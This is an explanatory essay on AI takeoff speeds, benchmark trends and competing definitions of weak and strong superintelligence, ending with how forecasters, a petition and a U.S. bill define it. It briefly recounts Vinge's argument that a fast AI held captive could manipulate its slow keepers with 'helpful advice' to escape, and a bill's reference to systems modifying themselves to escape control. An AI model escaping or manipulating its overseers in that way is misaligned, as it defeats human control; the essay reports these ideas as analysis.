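AI crossed the human range much faster on a more recent test, ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top AI score of 3.0% as of 14 May 2025, and ARC Prize reported a score of 92.5% in July 2026. The average person who took the test scored 60%, so AI went from far below that average to well above it in about fourteen months.

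This shows that the decades in the table can't be used to predict how fast current AI can improve at a new kind of problem. It doesn't show how long AI took to cross the human range, because an average doesn't include the scores of the best and worst people. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that they used over 400 untrained participants to check that people could solve every puzzle. This check shows what people can solve as a group, and some individuals may still score above 92.5%.

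The low starting score also depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 but 53.0% on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, which has the same format. The older puzzles take people about 30 seconds each and the newer ones about 300. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average online worker solved 77% of a public set of the older puzzles. So o3 could look fairly close to human level on ARC-AGI-1 but far below it on ARC-AGI-2.

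Percentages can also make steady progress look like a leap. Suppose a model's odds of solving a puzzle grow by about half every month, taking its score from 3.0% to 92.5% in fourteen months. The score is 12% after three and a half months, 38% after seven and 73% after ten and a half. It gains 9 points in the first quarter of the period and 35 in the third, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

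Unlike chess ratings, some benchmarks have a maximum score, which makes them least informative about progress above human level. Once a model solves nearly every puzzle, its score can barely rise, whether its ability has levelled off or is growing faster than before.

### Reasons to expect a threshold

AI could cross the human range gradually and still change suddenly along the way. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it probably will, and explain why in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

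Some writers compare AI to nuclear fission. In a mass of uranium, each neutron produces some average number of new neutrons, and adding uranium raises that number smoothly. If the number is 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a hundred generations, and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after a hundred generations and 21 million after a thousand. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in the cause greatly changes the result.

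People who argue that intelligence has thresholds mainly cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet only humans have gone to the Moon.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers two replies. The first is that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for engineering ability. If it had selected for engineering, some apes might have had some ability at it, and the step to humans would look smaller. The second is that humans may owe their success more to language, which lets groups build up knowledge, than to better individual brains. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that language may not be a threshold for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of it from the start.

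They also say that making a model three or four times larger might or might not be enough to cross a threshold. By the figures they give, models have already grown far more than that. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That growth is equivalent to repeating the increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's five or six times. The models became much more useful, but none left its rivals behind as humans left other animals. The comparison with brains is loose, and a threshold may still lie ahead.

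Another possibility is that AI lacks one final component, such as long-term memory, and would become much more capable once somebody supplied it.

Aviation provides an example of this pattern. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that planes improved in both speed and range until one flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, about four times as fast as the record liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped because planes had reached the necessary range. Someone following the progress of planes could have predicted the jump, even though it would have surprised anyone following only the crossing record.

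AI Impacts argues generally against expecting large jumps in economic value. If everyone knows that reaching some level of performance will be very profitable, developers will spend heavily to reach it early, and the cost will use up much of the gain. The customer gets a much better product at a much higher price. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theoretical argument. The argument also depends on developers knowing where the threshold is, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody does.

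Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a feedback loop when AI can build better AI. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and rarely go fast or far enough to dominate events. Such a loop could also begin well before AI reached human level at everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their main argument, which is that superintelligence would kill everyone. That argument requires only that AI keep improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people at predicting and steering the world. But thresholds affect how soon people need to act, because if nobody knows where they are, waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at every mental task could leave very little time.

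### Measuring a jump

Katja Grace, who wrote several of the AI Impacts pages, measures how sudden an advance is by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. An advance is a discontinuity if it pushes a measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in computer chess in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. It came soon after programs had overtaken the best human, but there was no reason for that to make them improve faster.

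Large discontinuities are rare. Grace examined 37 historical trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and another five that added between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Fission, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their model, did produce a huge jump, but few technologies have done anything similar. AI Impacts has seen no convincing argument that a large jump is much more likely near AGI than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

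Grace's measure needs an established trend, which new benchmarks don't have. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its designers generally don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful. When the top score was 3.0%, nobody had a trend to extrapolate, so nobody can say how many years of progress the later rise represents.

### Continuous but steep

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, inverted Grace's definition in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). In a "continuous takeoff", powerful AI develops roughly as past progress would suggest, and no single project suddenly produces something much more capable than anything before it. If he is right, developers can deal with many problems as they arise, because each system will be only slightly more capable than the ones they already know how to monitor.

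Continuous progress can still be fast. Barnett gives the example of a type of AI that generates images, which made poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and almost photorealistic ones by late 2018, though each research paper had made only a small improvement on the last. Continuous progress can also leave some groups much more powerful than others. European countries conquered much of the world with rifles that had improved gradually over decades.

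The word "continuous" may still sound too reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson had estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could even take less time than a sudden one, because AI would help improve AI throughout.

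A continuous curve can also be hard to predict. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives the example of an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate before it starts to bend. A staircase is discontinuous, but anyone who has seen a few steps can predict the next one. The post argues that the real disagreement is over how much future AI progress will resemble past progress, and suggests the words "historical" and "ahistorical" instead.

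Whether a change counts as a break with the past depends on which part of the past a forecaster uses. Barnett raises this problem in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution. By Barnett's definition, the 1800s might count as a break with the past, even though there was no single sudden jump.

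The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it was about 400 years ahead of its time if she assumes that ships had been growing at a constant rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if she fits a curve that keeps getting steeper. The steeper curve matches the earlier records of warships better, but it also implies that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. In fact, nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

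## What do weak and strong superintelligence mean?

Takeoff usually ends at superintelligence, which could take several forms. A machine might think the same kinds of thoughts as people but much faster, have better thoughts, or run as so many copies that together they outthink humanity. Weak superintelligence, the simplest case, is a human-like mind that runs much faster than a human brain. "Strong superintelligence" has two meanings, and a machine could fit either without fitting the other.

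### Vinge's dog

The distinction goes back at least to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity". It is enough for his argument because prisoners with that much time don't have to be brilliant to escape.

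He expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, one week contains about 19,000 years of thought, and later in the essay he says that a mind whose capacity never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up through a thousand years of "doggy living", would gain any human insight, and he clearly thought it wouldn't. He added that it might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but his most definite suggestion was that such minds would communicate at variable rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

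Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a draft entry for an introduction to transhumanism, made the same distinction but used the word "superintelligence". Weak superintelligence would come from running a human-like brain at a higher clock speed, perhaps after uploading a person onto a computer. Strong superintelligence is both faster than a human brain and "qualitatively superior". Bostrom repeated the point about dogs but was more cautious about people, writing only that "some people think" an intellect could exist that no human brain could match at any speed. He also warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

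He was right to be cautious. The dog example shows that speed can't make up for every difference between minds, but not that a mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

### Which minds count

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from getting on with people to making scientific discoveries. It could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

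The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, although both can do things that no individual can. Bostrom's reasons were that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

A weak superintelligence might fail this definition too. Suppose someone uploads a person of average ability and runs the upload a thousand times faster. It would outperform everyone at any task that requires only patience. In conversation, it would have 33 minutes to think during a two-second pause. But it might never have an original idea in physics, in which case it wouldn't be much smarter than the best human brains at science. The fast mind in the 1998 entry is most clearly superintelligent if it starts as a copy of somebody exceptional.

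The philosopher David Chalmers avoided the problem by not counting speed as intelligence at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

On this scale, an upload of an average person counts as AI however fast it runs. Chalmers thought the steps from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++ might each take years, but he allowed decades for each to be safe. He admitted that the scale assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The mouse comparison illustrates how large the last step is but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

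### Two meanings of "strong"

Vinge, and Bostrom in 1998, used "strong superintelligence" to mean a machine that thinks in a qualitatively better way than a human mind. In Bostrom's 2014 takeoff diagram, the term means a machine far more capable than all of humanity combined.

| Text | Term | What the machine must be | Could speed alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | strong superhumanity | more than a human-equivalent mind run faster | no |
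| Bostrom, 1998 | strong superintelligence | faster than a human brain and better in kind | no |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI++ | as far beyond the best human as that person is beyond a mouse | no |
| Bostrom, 2014 | strong superintelligence | vastly beyond humanity's combined ability | perhaps |

A single machine that thought ten times as fast as a person and understood mathematics that no human could follow after a lifetime of study would be strong in the 1998 sense, because it would be better in kind than a human mind. It would still fall well short of the 2014 sense, because it couldn't try the world's lawsuits, diagnose its patients and design its aircraft all at once, as humanity does.

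A billion uploads of capable people, each running at 1,000 times human speed, would do a trillion person-years of thinking every year. That is more than a hundred times as much as the roughly seven billion people alive in 2014 could do. If thinking time adds up to ability, the uploads' combined ability would far exceed humanity's. Yet each upload would be only weakly superintelligent, and none would have a kind of thought that a person couldn't have.

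Takeoff would therefore end at different times under the two meanings. The brilliant single machine would end takeoff in the 1998 sense on the day somebody switches it on, but building enough copies to end it in the 2014 sense might take years. The uploads would end takeoff in the 2014 sense but may never end it in the 1998 sense.

### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book also divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's reading-group notes about the chapter on these forms, compares them to three ways to be a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

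Speed superintelligence is a newer name for weak superintelligence, a system that does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller intellects that, overall, vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general fields. It improves when it gains members or when somebody organises them better.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom illustrated quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have certain mental abilities with people who lack them. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, compares Albert Einstein with someone less able. Yudkowsky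 considers the gap between two such people tiny, so the examples leave a lot of doubt about how large a difference in quality has to be.

Bostrom's standard for collectives is also odd. A commenter on Grace's notes objects that he normally compares a superintelligence with individual people, but compares a collective with existing collectives. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. Yet large organisations have long had more general ability than any one person, and none has had an intelligence explosion.

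One reply is that Bostrom mainly cares about something that could outperform the whole human race and that nobody could resist. Walmart and South Korea can each do far more than any individual, but neither is about to become invincible or improve itself explosively. This explains Bostrom's choice of standard, but anyone who expects an explosion from AI also needs to explain why organisations haven't improved themselves explosively. There are plausible explanations, such as that nobody can copy a company's staff or edit their brains.

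The differences between the forms may matter less in the long run, because each form could be used to create the others. For example, a speed superintelligence could spend a subjective century designing a mind of better quality. In Grace's summary, Bostrom says the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks they can do themselves, but have the same "indirect reach".

An example from Chalmers shows how quickly speed might lead to quality. He supposes that a machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The first generation takes two years of outside time, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. After ten generations and a little under four years, the latest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured that way.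 Without the gain in speed, ten generations would take 20 years.

Chalmers pointed out that the sum reaches infinity within four years and that physics would stop the process before then. He also stressed that an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence are logically independent. A machine might be able to build faster copies of itself easily but be unable to build more intelligent ones.

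### A thousand times faster

Bostrom expected digital minds to have a large advantage in speed. According to Grace's notes, he estimated that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. But a digital mind might need many more steps for each thought, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster.

At 1,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes 8.8 hours and a century takes 36.5 days. Bostrom's own examples, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes from the book, are more extreme. A mind running 10,000 times faster could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind at 10,000 times human speed could watch it fall for several hours. (Bostrom is a little generous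 here. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

The teacup also illustrates the main weakness of a fast mind, which is that the world outside it doesn't speed up. If a drug's long-term effects take five years to appear in patients, a researcher thinking at 1,000 times human speed would wait 5,000 subjective years to see them. An astronomer with a fast mind would still have to wait for an event that occurs once a decade.

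The benefit of speed therefore depends on how much of a project consists of waiting for the world. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time, and thinking takes up the rest, then

Speed-up of the project = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000)

| Share of the project spent waiting | How much faster it finishes |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

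If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. A farmer who thought ten times faster would still get only one summer a year, as one of Grace's commenters points out. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects fast thinking to transform medicine or agriculture within weeks.

But the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. With centuries to prepare, a researcher could choose better experiments, replace some with calculations and get more out of old data. Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might also cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where its surroundings could keep up with it. The formula gives a fair estimate if the fast mind carries out a project exactly as people would, but the real speed-up would probably be larger. It would be largest in mathematics and programming, which need few experiments outside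 a computer.

### A thousand copies

A thousand copies of a mind at normal speed do as much thinking in a year as one copy at 1,000 times the speed. The two are equally good at work that splits into independent parts. For example, if checking a contract takes a day at normal speed, either could check a thousand unrelated contracts in a day.

The fast mind and the copies differ when each step of a task depends on the last. If such a proof takes one person a year, the fast mind finishes it in 8.8 hours, but the copies still need a year. Grace gives the more ordinary example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a bit sooner than one.

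The copies also have to tell each other what they are doing. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, and even a well-organised group spends part of its time on meetings and reports. Grace concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. This holds for pure thought, because the fast mind can do each worker's job in turn, but a collective can't always match a comparable fast mind.

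She considers one exception, which is that groups often do well because their members know different things and approach problems differently. But a fast mind could also get diversity by trying many approaches one after another. A thousand identical copies would have no diversity until their experiences started to differ.

The history of science is some evidence that adding minds has poor returns. Another of Grace's commenters, who had compared several lists of important advances, estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues produce and funders can't tell what deserves money.

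Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist described the research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were so simple that many people could have done them. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking flawless sheets of different materials, wiring them up and then destroying the surface they sat on.

The two explanations have different implications for superintelligence. If organisation is the problem, it would slow down a thousand copies but not a single fast mind. If discoveries are getting harder, both would slow down. As several commenters recognised, we can't tell from the lists which explanation is right. The lists also depend on somebody's opinion of which advances were important.

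### Is quality only speed?

A note in Bostrom's book raises a puzzle about the idea of a better kind of mind. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, one step at a time. If a quality superintelligence is a computer program, a clerk could work through the program by hand and get the same answers. Its only advantage over the clerk would seem to be speed.

A dog couldn't do this even with extra time, because it can't follow written instructions. This weakens Vinge's analogy, since people can follow them and so may already have passed the only threshold that matters in principle.

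In practice, the clerk is hopelessly slow. A processor can perform a billion simple steps in a second, but a clerk who performs one step a second would need nearly 32 years without sleep to do the same work. Even at 1,000 times human speed, the clerk would need about 12 days.

Besides enough time, the clerk needs somebody to supply the right program. One of Grace's commenters imagines giving an unbelievably fast computer to a monkey, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. A person with the same computer would do better, but would still struggle to think of a program that could solve most real problems. Trying every program in turn wouldn't work either, because there are about 10^90 programs only 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The clerk can run a superintelligence's program without being able to invent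 it or understand its answers, so it seems wrong to credit the clerk with the intelligence.

Another reply is that people make too many mistakes, but mistakes make the clerk slower without making the task impossible, because the clerk can repeat each step and take the majority answer. A clerk who gets 5% of steps wrong has about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. With seven attempts at every step, and independent mistakes, that chance rises to 98%.

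The best reply is that a faster mind does every task in proportionally less time, while a better method makes some tasks enormously quicker and leaves others unchanged. Suppose a clerk sorts a list of n items by comparing every item with every other, which takes about n² comparisons. A better method takes about n × log₂ n. That is about 100 times fewer comparisons on a list of 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer on a list of a million. No single increase in speed would match the better method, because the increase needed keeps growing with the length of the list.

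Speed and quality overlap, since a fast mind has more time to look for better methods and can check its work more often. The difference matters when finding a method requires an idea that even a fast mind is unlikely to have in any reasonable time. In *Satori Before Singularity*, a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan imagined a society of human-level AIs living at enormous speed in a virtual world, with no shortage of food, energy or materials. He asked whether they would reach a limit that a different kind of mind could pass, and answered with a qualified yes, because he thought that human cognition has a specific limitation.

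Quality therefore differs from speed in a takeoff, which has to happen within a limited number of years, but the difference may disappear given unlimited time.

### Which intelligence?

All these definitions use the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) mentions a list of 71 definitions. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, criticizes him for not defining the word.

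James Fodor's complaint is that Bostrom uses several. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three meanings in the book:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do
- a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ, that represents general mental effectiveness
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end

Fodor argues that Bostrom's argument fails because it needs "intelligence" to mean different things at different points. If it means being good at every human cognitive task, a superintelligence must be good at designing AI, since that is one of the tasks. But Bostrom's equation for takeoff needs a single quantity that can grow, and a collection of separate skills doesn't provide one. If intelligence is instead a single quantity like IQ, it can grow exponentially, but a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless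 at designing AI.

A commenter replies that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind may account for nearly all human reasoning. This fairly answers the claim that separate skills can't improve quickly together. But Fodor is still right that somebody has to show they would, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

His objection barely affects weak superintelligence, because an engineer can compare a mind with a faster copy of itself by timing both on the same task, without a theory of intelligence. It is a much bigger problem for strong superintelligence in either sense, because nobody has a unit for being better in kind, or a way to add up the abilities of seven billion people and compare the total with a machine. Bostrom's 1997 definition partly avoids this problem by checking one field at a time, but someone must still decide which fields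 to include and how large a difference counts as "much smarter".

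## How do forecasters, laws and companies define superintelligence today?

Bostrom's early definition required a superintelligence to be "much smarter" than the best human brains, without specifying how much. Forecasters now need a more exact definition to model when superintelligence will arrive. Legislators need one too, because some of them want to make building it punishable by prison.

### Twice the gap

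The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* originally left the margin vague. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, artificial superintelligence is a system "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task". By December 2025 they had replaced "vastly" with a rule. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes two milestones for general ability:

- A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly every cognitive task.
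- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

The footnotes define TED-AI by the jobs it could automate. A system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the present-day US economy, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. This condition excludes a system that could do every job but needs too much computing power to do many at once.

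This test has the advantage that jobs are easier to observe than intelligence. But nobody will be able to carry it out as written, because "present day" means 2025. By the time a TED-AI exists, employers will have reorganised around earlier AI systems, and some of the jobs may be gone. An examiner would have to estimate how well the system would have done a sample of 2025 jobs.

An ASI must do the same jobs at a much higher standard, which depends on the median professional. The AI Futures Project defines that professional as the median person among everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance exams, if they had all been professionally trained in the task. It doesn't use actual professionals because real professions differ too much in size and quality to be a fair basis for comparison. If a profession admits only brilliant people, its median member is close to its best, so a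 machine could be twice that gap ahead of everyone without being much better.

### The rule in chess ratings

Chess is one of the few fields in which anyone can apply this rule with simple arithmetic, because Elo ratings measure strength in points. Suppose that the median professional has a rating of 2500, the minimum for the grandmaster title, and that the best human has 2850, a round figure near the top of the human range. The gap is 350 points, so superintelligence at chess starts at

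2850 + 2 × 350 = 3550

The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. On these figures, chess programs became superintelligent by eight points, some 14 years after they overtook the best human. The result depends heavily on the rating of the median professional, since each point taken off it raises the threshold by two:

| Median professional | Gap to the best human | Threshold for superintelligence | Program rated 3558 |
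|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 250 | 3350 | passes easily |
| 2500 | 350 | 3550 | just passes |
| 2400 | 450 | 3750 | fails |
| 2000 | 850 | 4550 | fails by almost 1,000 points |

The last row is probably closest to what the AI Futures Project has in mind. Most people who take the SATs have no particular gift for chess, so although nobody knows what rating the median one would reach after professional training, 2000 seems more likely than 2500. In that case, programs that no human can realistically beat still aren't superintelligent at chess. They may never be, because even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who plays well enough to draw, which limits how high ratings can go.

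Games against people wouldn't reveal the difference either. By the standard Elo formula, a program rated 3550 should score about 98% against a human rated 2850, and one rated 4550 should score 99.99%, so the human loses practically every game to both. Examiners would have to have the programs play each other, and ratings from those games aren't strictly comparable with human ones.

### Fields without ratings

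Most work has no equivalent of an Elo rating. Tax advisers, for example, don't compete head to head, and their clients may never learn which gave better advice. Many tasks also leave little room for improvement. If the best payroll clerk already makes no mistakes, no machine can be twice as far ahead.

The AI Futures Project has a general method for measuring the gap. It starts with an endless supply of professionals, as if from parallel Earths, and asks what percentage of them the AI would outperform. It then uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to convert that percentage into a number of standard deviations above the median. If s is that number, the rule is

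s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median))

The median has an s of zero. If the best human is one in a million, their s is about 4.75, and an ASI must reach about 14.3. Roughly one person in 5 × 10^45 would reach that level, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

No sample of real people can show what such an ability would look like. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten uses runners to illustrate the problem. If their average speed is 5 metres per second and the standard deviation is 1, somebody nine standard deviations above average runs at 14 metres per second. Here a standard deviation is a fixed amount of speed, as in ordinary usage. The AI Futures method works backwards from rank, so it specifies how rare a runner would be rather than how fast. The two approaches agree only if speeds still follow a bell curve far beyond the speed of any runner who has ever lived.

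The rule works inside a forecasting model, which needs a numerical target, though the AI Futures Project describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. Nobody could use the rule outside the model to certify that a system was an ASI.

### Beating one expert or a whole field

Other definitions differ mainly in whom the machine has to beat. At the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, it must outperform every skilled person, but any margin will do. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets a higher bar. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he grades general-purpose AI as follows:

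- Human-competitive AI performs tasks at an average human level.
- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy.
- Full AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.
- Superintelligence far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise".

A machine slightly better than the best expert at every cognitive task would therefore count as superhuman for Morris and colleagues, a TED-AI for the forecasters and an AGI for Aguirre. Aguirre points out that no person has this kind of intelligence, which is more like that of a large group of top experts combined.

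As a minimum for superintelligence, he suggests imagining many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. He allows the superiority to be in generality, quality, speed or something else, but doesn't give a figure that a system must reach. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether AI surpasses people at predicting and steering the world, rather than counting tasks or experts. That ability is closer to what makes AI dangerous, but it is no easier to measure.

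*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is more specific about the group. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It must do this in virtually every field. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't count because each is superhuman in only one domain.

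The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no machine could be sure of beating them. The researchers considered a different definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI once a large group of people working with it can do virtually no better than the system alone. They rejected it partly because it might set the bar much higher. They also thought it would mislead readers into thinking people had no role left, when someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things people find worthwhile.

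No one will hire 30,000 experts for a decade to provide the comparison, but examiners could roughly approximate it by giving the system problems that large research fields worked on throughout the 2010s and failed to solve. The most promising examples so far are in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A run of comparable successes in medicine, engineering and economics would be good evidence of an ASI, but even spectacular success in mathematics alone would not be.

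### A scale that stops too soon

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to make every level testable. The scale is named after Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory and value for money, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which lowers the total for uneven systems. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. A single zero reduces the total to zero, unlike in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring.

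Level 4 is full AGI, and level 5 is superintelligence, meaning a system better than humans at any task. To reach the higher levels, a system must also pass practical tests. In one, it must find and install a new tool without help and perform better with it. Examiners then remove the tool, and the improvement must disappear, which shows that the tool caused it. In another, the system must keep most of its performance while the software around it changes, without anyone making repairs.

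An auditor could run these tests. The combined score is less useful for superintelligence, because each of the ten scores stops at 1 when the system reaches an upper reference point. Chojecki suggests the performance of an expert team as one possible reference point, but then a system ten times as good as the team gets the same score as one that equals it. Examiners could choose a higher reference point, but they would need tasks hard enough to show the difference.

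The main definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | By how much | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every skilled person | any margin | contests with top experts on an agreed list of tasks |
| AI Futures Project | the best humans | twice their lead over a trained median person | a rating scale, where one exists |
| Keep the Future Human | collective human expertise | no figure | no test proposed |
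| *From AGI to ASI* | tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | about ten times faster | old unsolved problems from many fields |

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that now has over 71,000 signatures. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

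That sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), leaves out "significantly" and requires AI to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained the word as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A machine that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence according to the press release, but not according to the other two descriptions.

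The signatories don't all seem to mean the same thing by "superintelligence" either. The actor Stephen Fry said that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the prohibition can never end, because one condition for ending it is that people can control the technology.

The vagueness does little harm in a petition. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. It probably helped that supporters as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry didn't have to agree on a threshold. A law has to be more exact, because people need to know whether they are breaking it.

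### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Reason (2025) reported that the programme would have to assess whether AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence and recommend ways to manage or prevent this, "including potential nationalization".

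Summaries of the bill differ on whether a superintelligence must be smarter than people. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the definition covers systems that run on their own for long periods, "match or exceed" human thinking in most fields, and might modify themselves to escape human control, so a system no smarter than people could qualify. Congress Docket describes the cognitive requirement as "superhuman" performance.

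By contrast, the bill counts an AI system as "advanced" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, Congress Docket reports, though the energy secretary could change the definition with the approval of Congress. A regulator can check the number of operations against a developer's records without judging how clever the system is.

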